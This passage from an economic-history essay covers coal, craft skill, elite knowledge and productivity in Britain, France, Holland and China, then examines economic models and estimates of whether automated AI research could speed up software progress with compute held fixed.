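Coal is the other half of Allen's argument, and Kenneth Pomeranz also gives it a central place. In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021) test coal's role by comparing the growth of European cities at different distances from coalfields between 1300 and 1900. They use population as a proxy for economic activity because historians lack income figures for most cities. The data cover 2,180 cities, according to Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*.

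Cities near coal grew no faster than others before 1750, but substantially faster afterwards. This comparison over time strengthens the design because, if coalfields simply lay in favourable places, with good rivers or fertile soil, nearby cities should have grown faster in earlier centuries too.

A second difficulty is that people look for coal where they need it, so a coalfield might have opened because a nearby city was growing. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke therefore also used distance from rocks of the Carboniferous period, when most of Europe's coal formed. Cities could not have influenced where those rocks lie, and the result still held. In an earlier version of the paper, they calculated that coal accounted for at least 60 per cent of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900, and found that the effect remained when they left out the United Kingdom.

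The last finding means that coal mattered on the Continent too, so France's more limited supplies could have held it back. But comparing cities can exaggerate coal's total effect. Suppose 10,000 people leave a city without coal for one that has it. The difference between the two cities grows by 20,000, but the total number of people living in cities stays the same. Some of coal's apparent contribution may therefore have been people moving from one place to another.

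Gregory Clark and David Jacks reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2007. They used coal and firewood prices and the rents that mine owners paid to estimate what Britain would have lost without its own coal, and found that this coal had contributed very little to growth during the Industrial Revolution. The two results are partly compatible, because Clark and Jacks estimated the cost of replacing British coal, for instance with imports, whereas Fernihough and O'Rourke measured where cities grew. If Britain could have imported coal cheaply, its own coal would have affected the location of industry more than its total size. But Clark and Jacks's estimate depends on how well they guessed prices in an economy that never existed.

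Coal regions later lost their advantage. *Fickle Fossils* (2025) extends Fernihough and O'Rourke's work to the period after the coal industry declined. Regions that had more cities before the Industrial Revolution adjusted better, presumably because they had more than coal to rely on.

### Mechanics in the English counties

If machines were cheap in Britain, one reason may be that many people there could make them. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda (2023) tested this within England in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, which asks why some counties industrialised between the 1760s and the 1830s while others did not. They found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high, and that literacy, banks and proximity to coal explained little. An earlier version of the study covers 41 counties and measures success by the growth of the textile industry.

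No census counted craftsmen in the eighteenth century, so Kelly and colleagues used the 1851 census instead. *The Last Crusade*, an essay on the Progress Forum website, explains that they counted men over 60 who were blacksmiths, millwrights, watchmakers, gunsmiths, locksmiths, toolmakers and similar workers. Most of these men would have begun their apprenticeships around the 1790s. Kelly and colleagues then compared this number with textile employment in 1831 and 1851, allowing for the flow of rivers that could drive mills, distance from coal, and access to markets.

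This evidence is weak because it comes too late. By the 1790s spinning machines had been spreading for two decades, so a boy in Lancashire might have become a mechanic because the mills were already there. Men could also have moved to the mills at any time before 1851. *The Wheels of Change* (Van der Beek, Mokyr and Sarid, 2024) avoids much of this problem by using tax registers that list apprentices and their masters between 1710 and 1750, before any of the famous spinning machines. It focuses on wrights, especially the millwrights who built and repaired watermills. The presence of wrights, together with mills that dated back to the Middle Ages, strongly influenced where English industry was located up to the eve of the Industrial Revolution.

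This makes it more likely that skill came before industry. But if the same places had had mills and wrights since the thirteenth century, their presence alone cannot explain why growth sped up in the eighteenth. Something must have made the wrights' skills more valuable, such as new machines to build.

Allen says high wages encouraged machinery, while Kelly and colleagues find industry where wages were low. Both could be true, because wages that were low for England could still be high compared with those abroad. Suppose a day's labour costs 15 pence in London, 10 in Lancashire and 7 in France. A manufacturer who has decided to build a mill in England will choose Lancashire, where labour is still expensive enough to make a machine worthwhile. However, Pseudoerasmus notes that Scotland industrialised almost at the same time as England despite its lower wages, which suggests that wages did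 not have to be especially high.

Pseudoerasmus had for a time reconciled the two sides by treating Mokyr's argument as one about the supply of inventions and Allen's as one about the demand for them. The price of the French jenny fits this well. If France had fewer people who could build machines, each machine would have cost more, and low demand would have given fewer people a reason to learn how to build them. France also tried to recruit people from abroad. Part of Holker's job was to attract British manufacturers, which suggests that French officials thought the missing input was practical experience. They had plenty of scientists to consult, but the historian John Harris, cited in Mokyr's *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017), argued that for a while French scientists gave steelmakers misleading and useless advice.

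The conflict over coal is easier to understand. Kelly and colleagues studied textiles up to the 1830s, when many mills still used water power. Fernihough and O'Rourke studied cities up to 1900, by which time steam had spread to railways, ironworks and most manufacturing. Coal could therefore have mattered little to the first cotton mills but a great deal to late nineteenth-century cities.

### Readers of the *Encyclopédie*

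English literacy rates do not predict which counties industrialised, but average education may be the wrong measure. The knowledge of a few thousand well-informed people might matter more than literacy among most labourers. Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer tested this idea for France in *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2015).

Squicciarini and Voigtländer counted subscribers to the *Encyclopédie* in each city, relative to its population. This French reference work, edited by Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert, described crafts and machines as well as philosophy and science. It was expensive, so its subscribers were mostly wealthy people interested in new knowledge. Cities with more subscribers per person grew faster once French industrialisation had begun. Literate places were already richer, but literacy did not predict how fast they grew.

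Squicciarini and Voigtländer also found that French firms in the 1840s were more productive in places with more subscribers, particularly in industries where technology was changing quickly. This supports the idea that educated people helped bring new techniques into local businesses. But subscribers were also rich and well connected, and they may have chosen to live in cities with good prospects. The analysis controlled for many such differences, but others that could not be measured could still explain some of the result.

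If Lyon had more readers of the *Encyclopédie* than some other French towns, Squicciarini and Voigtländer's result helps explain why it did better than they did, but not why Britain led France. The *Encyclopédie* was French, and France had as distinguished an elite as any country in Europe. The result also fits poorly with the invention of the jenny. Hargreaves, its inventor, could not read, and his first backer, Robert Peel, was a small farmer and cloth merchant. As Allen says, one exception does not refute a theory about elites, but it raises doubts about how many inventions the theory covers.

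One possible answer is that educated elites found out about new techniques and paid for them, while craftsmen built the machines and kept them running. France would then have had strong elites but weaker craftsmen. This is plausible, but neither the *Encyclopédie* study nor Kelly and colleagues compared French craftsmen with British ones.

### Belief in progress and the market for ideas

Mokyr's explanation begins with educated people's beliefs. He argues that in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, more of them came to think that people could use knowledge of nature to improve everyday life, and that they ought to collect and share it for that purpose. He calls this movement the Industrial Enlightenment. It worked through books such as the *Encyclopédie*, learned societies, and meetings between manufacturers and scientists.

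Mokyr describes the wider setting as a market for ideas. Europe's scholars competed to persuade one another, and no single ruler controlled all of them. Printing and a common language helped them read each other's work, and Mokyr adds that they came to share standards for accepting or rejecting ideas. This competition could make bad ideas easier to discard, because theories faced criticism from people who had no reason to protect their authors.

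Mokyr's best example outside steam is water power. Engineers had been improving waterwheels slowly for nearly two thousand years, and then progress suddenly accelerated in the eighteenth century as people combined better experiments with mathematics. But a market for ideas that covered Europe cannot explain why growth began in Britain rather than France, where many of the leading thinkers lived. His argument is much stronger as an explanation of why Europe moved ahead of China.

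Beliefs are hard to measure, but researchers can now use computers to look for them in very large numbers of books. In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress in the Run-up to the Industrial Revolution*, Ali Almelhem, Murat Iyigun and colleagues (2023) analysed about 173,000 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They sorted the works by subject and measured how far their vocabulary expressed a belief in progress. From the seventeenth century, the language of science became less like the language of religion. Works about industry, especially those that combined science with political economy, also came to express a stronger belief in progress.

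The early date means that people were not just celebrating factories that already existed. But English productivity had probably begun to rise around 1600, so slow growth may have encouraged the belief in progress as much as the belief encouraged growth. The study also covers only works printed in England, so without a similar count of French books, we cannot tell whether the English believed in progress more strongly than their neighbours.

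Political institutions did differ between the two countries. French kings had sometimes seized the fortunes of their richest subjects, as Louis XIV did with the financier Nicolas Fouquet in 1661, whereas the British Parliament limited what a king could take. Yet British law did little for Hargreaves. Crowds broke into his house and workshop and destroyed his jennies, and in 1770 a lawyer told him he could not enforce his patent because he had already sold some of the machines. James Watt did profit from a patent, so the law protected some inventors, but not reliably.

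The French state also spent generously on inventors. It financed Jacques Vaucanson's automatic loom and Nicolas Cugnot's steam tractor, neither of which found a commercial use at the time. France could produce ambitious machines, but on Allen's view it had too few customers for whom they were worth buying.

### From counties to countries

Studies have measured the effects of mechanical skill, coal and educated elites on where industry or cities grew. None of them measures how much of the gap between Britain and France these factors explain. That would require knowing both the size of each factor's effect and how much more of it Britain had than France.

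Suppose each additional mechanic per thousand people raises the share of a county's workers in textiles by two percentage points. If England has ten mechanics per thousand and France has five, mechanics explain ten points of the difference between the countries' textile shares. If France also has ten, they explain none of it, even though each mechanic has the same effect as before. The *Encyclopédie* study may be a real example, because it found a strong effect in a country that already had plenty of what it measured.

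Comparisons within one country also cannot show whether conditions shared by the whole country mattered. Every English county had the same Parliament, patent law and national market, so these could have been essential to growth without explaining any of the differences between counties. Counties also compete. When Lancashire's textile industry expanded, it took business from older textile districts, and a study of counties can measure Lancashire's gain more easily than it can show whether England as a whole gained.

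Allen's calculation remains valuable despite its weak data because it compares countries directly. Its most uncertain parts are how much French spinners earned over a whole year and why a jenny cost so much in France. Payment records could settle the first question. The second concerns French workshops, and answering it would show whether prices and craft skill are rival explanations, since a shortage of people who could build the machine would have appeared in Allen's figures as a high price.

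Coal gives the clearest evidence that the inputs depended on one another. Europe had the same coal deposits throughout the Middle Ages, but they made nearby cities grow faster only after 1750, when people had engines and furnaces that could make much greater use of coal.

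## What the five episodes share and where they differ

The history of coal shows that a society can have an input and gain little from it until other inputs arrive. The table compares the five societies on six inputs. "Present" means that people who might have used the input could generally get it, and "partial" means that only some could, or that the input had serious limits. "Disputed" means that historians disagree.

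| Episode | Scientific method | Contact between scholars and craftsmen | Cheap copying of texts | Fuel | Capital and markets | Political tolerance of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellenistic Alexandria | Present | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Disputed |
| Medieval Islamic world | Present | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Disputed |
| Song China | Disputed | Partial | Present | Present | Disputed | Disputed |
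| Dutch Republic | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Present | Partial |
| Britain | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partial |

Song China's method is disputed because its scholars measured very well but built few explicit theories. Scholars and craftsmen had some contact in all five episodes. Ctesibius built pumps, the Banu Musa built fountains, Shen Kuo wrote down how Bi Sheng printed, and Stevin designed drainage mills. But in these four societies, most of the techniques that raised output came from people with no link to scholars. That was also true of British cotton spinning, so Britain is rated "present" for this contact mainly because of the steam engine.

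The Song entry for fuel refers to the north, where furnaces burned coal and coke. The Dutch had enough heat from peat and imported coal, but little mechanical power except from wind. On capital and markets, Needham and Lin disagree about how badly Chinese merchants fared. Merchants in the Islamic world traded widely but kept their partnerships small.

No society fully tolerated disruption. British crowds smashed spinning jennies and a sawmill, and Dutch guilds could keep new methods out of some towns. The evidence for the ancient world is little more than Finley's two anecdotes about emperors.

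Cheap copying may be necessary for lasting growth, but it is not enough by itself. Jason Crawford argues in *Why progress was so slow, for so long* that Gutenberg's press powered Europe's new scientific culture, and that medieval millwrights had little chance to learn anything beyond their apprenticeships. Books that exist in hundreds of copies are also much harder to lose than the works of Ctesibius. But China had printed books long before Gutenberg. In data that Broadberry and Zhai use, the number of Chinese book titles grew about eighteenfold between the 1400s and the 1620s, or 1.33 per cent a year, while income per person hardly changed.

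### Productivity in China, Holland and Britain

Broadberry and Zhai estimate growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the growth in output that changes in labour, land, capital and education don't explain. It includes the effects of new trade routes, better-run businesses and workers moving out of farming, so it measures innovation only in a broad sense. The table gives their estimates in per cent a year.

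| Place | Period | Income per person | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 980s–1120s | −0.09 | 0.13 |
| China | 1120s–1400s | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| China | 1400s–1620s | 0.03 | −0.18 |
| China | 1620s–1690s | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| China | 1690s–1840s | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Holland | 1540s–1620s | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Holland | 1620s–1660s | −0.86 | −0.95 |
| Holland | 1660s–1720s | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Holland | 1720s–1800s | −0.64 | −0.29 |
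| Britain | 1450s–1640s | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| Britain | 1640s–1690s | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Britain | 1690s–1830s | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Britain | 1830s–1860s | 1.11 | 0.36 |

TFP grew under the Northern Song, but population grew faster than farmland and income per person fell. Under the Ming and Qing, TFP mostly declined, in China as a whole and in the Yangzi delta. Holland's TFP grew faster before the 1620s than Britain's did in any of these periods, then fell sharply. Britain's TFP grew more slowly but kept growing from the 1640s onwards.

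The Chinese results are sensitive to how education is measured. Broadberry and Zhai use the number of book titles, but their series starts only in 1131. For the Northern Song, they enter zero growth in education, although the population grew by 0.87 per cent a year. If education had kept pace with population, TFP would have fallen by about 0.04 per cent a year. For most of the Ming period, the number of titles rose rapidly, which counts as a large increase in inputs and lowers estimated TFP. If education had grown only as fast as population, Ming TFP would have been roughly flat. Qing TFP still declines under the same assumption.

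The last Dutch figure looks like a mistake. It is based on Holland's population growing by 0.68 per cent a year between the 1720s and the 1800s, the same rate given for the 1620s to the 1660s. That would have raised the population by more than two thirds, yet Holland had fewer people after 1800 than in the 1670s. With a constant population, TFP would have been roughly flat, so Holland was probably stagnating rather than declining.

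Broadberry and Zhai also look for more direct signs of invention. They index the number of famous scientists in Britain and China, setting 1600 at 100. The British index rises much faster from the seventeenth century. Different scholars compiled the two lists, so the indices compare only growth. If Britain went from 5 scientists to 50 and China from 50 to 100, the British index would rise tenfold and the Chinese index would only double, though China would still have twice as many scientists.

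Their figures on apprentices are more informative about craft skill. About 12 per cent of English teenage boys began fee-paying apprenticeships around 1710, and 9 per cent around 1790. Training was common before the cotton mills, but it did not become more common as they spread. Broadberry and Zhai give no comparable figures for Holland or China, so the English figures cannot show that England had an advantage.

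Some of the British gain may have had little to do with science or craft. Between 1700 and 1800, farming's share of the workforce fell from 38.9 to 31.7 per cent in England but only from 41.6 to 40.7 per cent in the Netherlands. The carrying capacity of Britain's merchant fleet almost quadrupled between 1670 and 1780, while the Dutch fleet's fell by a fifth.

### Shrinking less

Holland's boom and collapse fit an argument by Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, that countries became rich mainly by shrinking less often and less severely. They break down average growth like this:

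average growth = (share of years with growth × average rate in those years) + (share of years with shrinking × average rate in those years)

Between 1700 and 1750, British income per person rose in 52 per cent of years, by an average of 2.85 per cent, and fell in the rest by an average of 2.78 per cent. The good years added 1.48 percentage points to annual growth and the bad years subtracted 1.33, leaving growth of 0.15 per cent a year. Between 1750 and 1800, good years were slightly more common, but income rose by an average of only 2.47 per cent in them, so they contributed less to growth than before. Growth still increased to 0.43 per cent a year because income fell by an average of only 1.98 per cent in bad years. Broadberry and Wallis find a similar pattern in 18 rich countries, where average growth rose from 1.40 per cent a year in 1820–1870 to 2.55 per cent in 1950–2008. Less shrinking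 accounts for about four fifths of that increase.

They doubt that new technology explains this, because faster invention should have made good years better as well as bad years milder. But two changes at once could have produced the British figures. Steadier incomes would have brought both good and bad years closer to zero growth, while invention could have raised growth in every year. A drop of about 0.6 points in the rates of both growth and shrinking, combined with a rise of 0.2 points in every year's growth, reproduces the figures. Something other than invention, such as better grain markets, could have made incomes steadier.

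Broadberry and Wallis think the deeper cause was political stability, though they admit that how this works is unclear. The British evidence fits this poorly, since in Broadberry and Zhai's estimates TFP grew fastest between the 1640s and the 1690s, when the country fought a civil war, executed one king and drove out another. Still, their argument exposes a gap in the table of inputs, which lists what helps people invent and produce but not what stops a society from losing its gains. Egypt's decayed canals and the Jurchen capture of Kaifeng suggest that such losses mattered.

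### Five cases and six inputs

If lasting growth requires some combination of these inputs, all fully present, then Britain's five inputs marked "present", out of six, allow 31 possible combinations. We can rule out any combination that was fully present in a society whose growth stopped. The Dutch had method, cheap copying, and capital and markets, so those inputs were not enough, alone or together. Song China had fuel and cheap copying, so fuel was not enough either, alone or with cheap copying. These two cases eliminate nine combinations. The other 22 fit all five cases equally well, and they range from contact between scholars and craftsmen alone to all five inputs together.

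Changing one mark for the Dutch can change the answer. If they get a "present" for contact because of Stevin's mills, every surviving combination includes fuel. If they get a "present" for fuel instead, because of peat and imported coal, every surviving combination includes contact. If they get both, no combination survives, and Britain must have had something that the table leaves out.

In *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (1975) imagined a statistical regression that explains when each country industrialised. There was only one first industrial revolution, so nobody can use such a regression to estimate the effect of even one factor. Some features of England that historians praise may have slowed its industrialisation.

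The five societies are also not independent cases. Newcomen's engine used a piston and cylinder, which Ctesibius had used in his pumps, and Copernicus used planetary models very similar to Ibn al-Shatir's. If each society added to what later ones could use, the earlier episodes helped cause the success they are being contrasted with.

### More people and more ideas

Several economists have built models in which growth takes off because population and knowledge accumulate. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. He also assumes a Malthusian trap, so better technology leads to more people rather than higher incomes. Together these give:

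growth rate of technology = *g* × *p*

growth rate of population = *g* × *p* / (1 − *α*)

Here *p* is population, *g* is inventiveness per person, and *α* measures how strongly output responds to extra labour. Population therefore grows faster the larger it gets. In Kremer's data, world population was about 320 million in 1100 and growing by 0.12 per cent a year. In 1750 it was 720 million and growing by 0.45 per cent. The growth rate rose with population, as predicted, but it almost quadrupled while population little more than doubled.

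Kremer argues that China's size is consistent with his model because inventions eventually spread between countries, so a populous country need not lead. The model therefore concerns when the world as a whole takes off, and it does not predict where. Among societies with no contact at all, he finds that those with more people at the start had faster technological change.

Charles Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, finds that a larger population was not enough to start lasting growth. In his simulation, people in the twentieth century produce 110,000 times as many new ideas a year as in 25,000 BC. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, and existing ideas making new ones easier to find for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from an increase in the share of output that goes to inventors, which Jones interprets as better property rights. But he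 chose this share to make the model match the population record. The factor of 245 could therefore include anything else that made people more inventive, such as printing or scientific method.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, argue that takeoff needs no special cause at all. In their model, people create new goods by modifying one existing good or combining up to four:

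*M*(next period) − *M*(now) = *P* × [*α*₁ × (single goods) + *α*₂ × (pairs) + *α*₃ × (triples) + *α*₄ × (groups of four)]

*M* is the number of kinds of goods, and *P* and the *α*s set the chance that an attempt produces something useful. Going from ten goods to twenty raises the number of possible attempts from 385 to 6,195. Variety therefore grows very slowly for a long time and then extremely fast. Koppl and colleagues conclude that takeoff was certain to happen eventually, but that its place and date were "largely accidental".

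They recognise that rulers who seize property discourage invention, and mention this as a reason why Chinese inventions often went unused. In the model, such seizure lowers *P* and only delays takeoff. But *P* multiplies everything on the right-hand side, so halving it makes takeoff take about twice as long. A takeoff that came 1,800 years after AD 1 would instead have come about 3,600 years after it, and historians want to explain differences of that size. The number of goods in the model also never falls, so the model cannot reproduce the losses of technique that followed some of the earlier episodes.

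Crawford's history of the threshing machine shows that these models have much in common with the idea of missing inputs. English royal documents mention such a machine in 1636, but early versions bruised the grain or broke. By about 1800, one workman had reportedly built almost all the threshing machines in England. They became common only around the mid-1800s, once machine shops first set up for steam engines could build them and railways could deliver them. Crawford's list of what an inventor in the 1300s lacked, from precision tools to investors, resembles the columns of the table. But he thinks these inputs developed together, because growth in each sped up the others.

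If scale is the main explanation, invention should have accelerated gradually across the world, and another country should have begun lasting growth before long if Britain had not. If the missing-input explanation is right, there should have been a break once one society had all the necessary inputs. World figures are too rough to show which happened. In England, Bouscasse and colleagues found no productivity growth from 1250 to 1600 and steady growth afterwards. That looks more like a break, but one country is a weak test of a theory about the whole world.

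### Was Britain lucky?

Crafts argues that historians should separate why industrialisation began in the eighteenth century from why it began in England. The chance of the key inventions appearing somewhere in Europe may have been very high by 1700, but where they appeared was partly luck. He compares this to Walsall's 2–0 win over Arsenal in the FA Cup, which does not prove that Walsall was the better team. The effects of early luck can last, because a country that makes one important invention is more likely to make the next. On this view, the inputs in the table affect the chance of success but do not guarantee it.

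If chance was important, other countries should have come close, and the winner should not have looked clearly superior beforehand. French inventors came close to inventing Hargreaves's spinning machine before he did at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s, and France granted more patents than England in the first half of the eighteenth century. Crafts also cites estimates that income per person rose by 27 per cent in France and 29 per cent in Britain between 1700 and 1780. Newer estimates cited by Broadberry and Zhai weaken that part of his case, because they show no long-run growth in French income per person between 1300 and 1800. In a later overview, *Industrialization* (2014), Crafts himself discussed advantages that had helped British productivity to grow.

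*Why England?* estimates the role of luck using a model fitted to the English economy between 1700 and 1850. In simulations with French conditions, France had a less than 25 per cent chance of industrialising faster than Britain. Even a one-in-five chance would make any confident account of Britain's superiority risky. But the result depends on the model, in which limits on fertility raise incomes and higher incomes make industrialisation more likely.

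The economist Chris Blattman suggests that China might have industrialised first if an accident had killed the inventor of the steam engine. This is much less plausible than France industrialising first, because Chinese income per person fell for most of the eighteenth century.

The chance argument explains the invention of machines better than their adoption. France had the spinning jenny within a few years of Britain, yet the machine spread far less there, and luck does not explain why so few French spinners bought one. Crafts could reply that Britain's head start discouraged French competitors, but they could have used the machine to supply their own large market.

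## Automated AI researchers with computing power held fixed: models and estimates

In Kremer's model of population and technology, a larger population finds more ideas, and the better technology that results feeds more people. Many forecasts of AI progress rely on a similar loop. Better software lets a company run more automated researchers on the same computers, and those researchers improve the software further. These forecasts hold computing power (compute) fixed, as Kremer did with land.

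If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers while a company kept the same chips, how much faster would its AI software improve, and would the pace keep rising? Software here means everything except hardware, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. In practice companies would keep buying chips, but holding them fixed shows what research labour could achieve by itself in the years before new chip factories and data centres are ready.

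### Each doubling has to pay for the next

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI progress could keep speeding up without additional hardware. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published the paper and calls this acceleration a "software intelligence explosion."

Suppose a company's chips can run one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. The easiest improvements are now gone, so the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes 50 per cent longer than the last.

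If the second doubling needed only three papers, two researchers would finish it in a month and a half. If that pattern continued, each doubling would take three quarters as long as the one before, and all of them together would take eight months. Real software can't improve without limit, so the returns would eventually have to fall, but nobody knows how far away that point is.

Software progress speeds up if each doubling of software takes less than twice as much research as the last. Forethought measures this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, though it can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. If *r* is 3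 and the first doubling again takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days.

### How high are the returns to research?

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. The best data are for image recognition, where efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. The margin of error runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so *r* could be below 1. Estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

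Forethought's best guess for *r* in AI software is between 1 and 4, partly because it counts new abilities as well as efficiency. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the past gains while their hardware was growing quickly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at that level and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

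These estimates involve a lot of judgement. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reach a median of 1.2 in six steps:

1. They start with 1.4, the estimate for image recognition.
2. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training can also produce more capable AI.
3. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools.
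4. They lower it to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing.
5. They lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer look for methods that suit ever larger machines.
6. They lower it to 1.2, because returns should fall as software approaches its limits.

The doubling in step 2 is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If Davidson and Houlden had used 1.7 and left the other steps in proportion, their result would have been almost exactly 1. Because the result is so uncertain, they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

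### A formula with labour and compute

Step 4 is the most controversial, because AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments. A million automated researchers might produce a million ideas a day and then have to wait for the chips to test them. Economists represent such cases with this formula:

Y = (aL^p + (1 − a)K^p)^(1/p)

Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour, and K is experimental compute, all set to 1 at today's levels. The weight on labour is a, and p measures how well labour and compute can replace each other. If p is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If p is 0, more labour always helps, but by less and less. If p is below 0, they are complements, and the pace of progress has a ceiling however many researchers join.

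For example, if a is 0.5, p is −0.2 and K stays at 1, multiplying labour by 900 makes L^p about 0.26. The average of 0.26 and 1 is 0.63, and raising that to the power of −5 gives a pace of progress about 10 times today's. With unlimited labour, L^p falls to zero, the average is 0.5, and the pace is 32 times today's. The table gives the same calculation for other values of p. The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − p).

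| p | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with twice the labour | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 30 | no limit |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has used this formula to argue that a software intelligence explosion would not last long. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, describes the argument. Economists have estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research is similar, p is about −0.4, and even unlimited labour would speed up progress by a factor of less than six. Progress would then slow again as ideas became harder to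 find. Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research. Across the economy, estimates of p range from −1.2 to −0.15.

The results depend heavily on a, which Davidson sets at 0.5 and considers less important than p. If companies spend their money well, a equals labour's share of research spending at today's inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If a is a third and p is −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to less than 8, and 900 times the labour makes progress only about four times faster.

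The weight also matters if p is 0 and there is no ceiling. Doubling labour with compute fixed then raises research effort by much less than a factor of two. If compute and labour grew equally fast in the past, an estimate of *r* from that period has to be multiplied by the weight, a. With a weight of one third, the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress slows down instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate by only a quarter in step 4. They argue that growing compute had not let researchers run more of the most important experiments, because those experiments had also become larger.

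### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. Companies should therefore have used far more compute per employee if compute can easily replace labour, but the ratio should hardly have changed if every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

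In the baseline version, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with 2.58 per cent more research compute per employee. That elasticity means labour and compute are good substitutes. It corresponds to a p of about 0.6, well above the level at which a ceiling appears.

Whitfill and Wu's other version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. If a company's research compute grows tenfold and its largest model also takes ten times as much compute, the company can't run any more of these experiments than before. They estimate an elasticity of −0.10 for this version. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the margin of error includes zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

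In the baseline version of the model, a software intelligence explosion is possible if *r* is high enough. In the version with large experiments, it would happen only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu point out that, in that case, human researchers could have caused an explosion without any automation.

Neither result is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute. They had a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This is an especially serious problem for the version with large experiments, because its main input is the ratio they assumed to be constant.

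Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. A different ratio would not affect the elasticities if it had stayed the same throughout the decade, but if the ratio changed much, both elasticities could be wrong. The companies' staff numbers also include people in sales and operations, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

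Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues infer from them that a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but add that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, but they can already predict some results from very small ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

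### Davidson's replies to the compute objection

In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson argues that estimates from the rest of the economy are weak evidence about AI research. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. The table above supports his argument. Doubling labour raises the pace by 33 to 41 per cent for every value of p shown, so errors in the data could easily hide the difference between a low ceiling on the pace and no ceiling.

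The economic estimates measure the effect of having more workers, but automated researchers could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. This is a good reason to expect more from automation than from hiring, although the figure is based on only eight people's guesses about a hypothetical company.

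He adds that p tends to be closer to 0 over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise production to use whatever has become plentiful. England's falling dependence on land may be an example, although it took about a century. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise their work within days or weeks. This is less convincing, because they would have to find out which new ways of working were better, and in AI research that might also require experiments.

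More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If a model needs half as much compute to reach the same ability, the company can run twice as many experiments at that level. Sceptics reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. Davidson answers that the number of these experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet software progress did not slow down.

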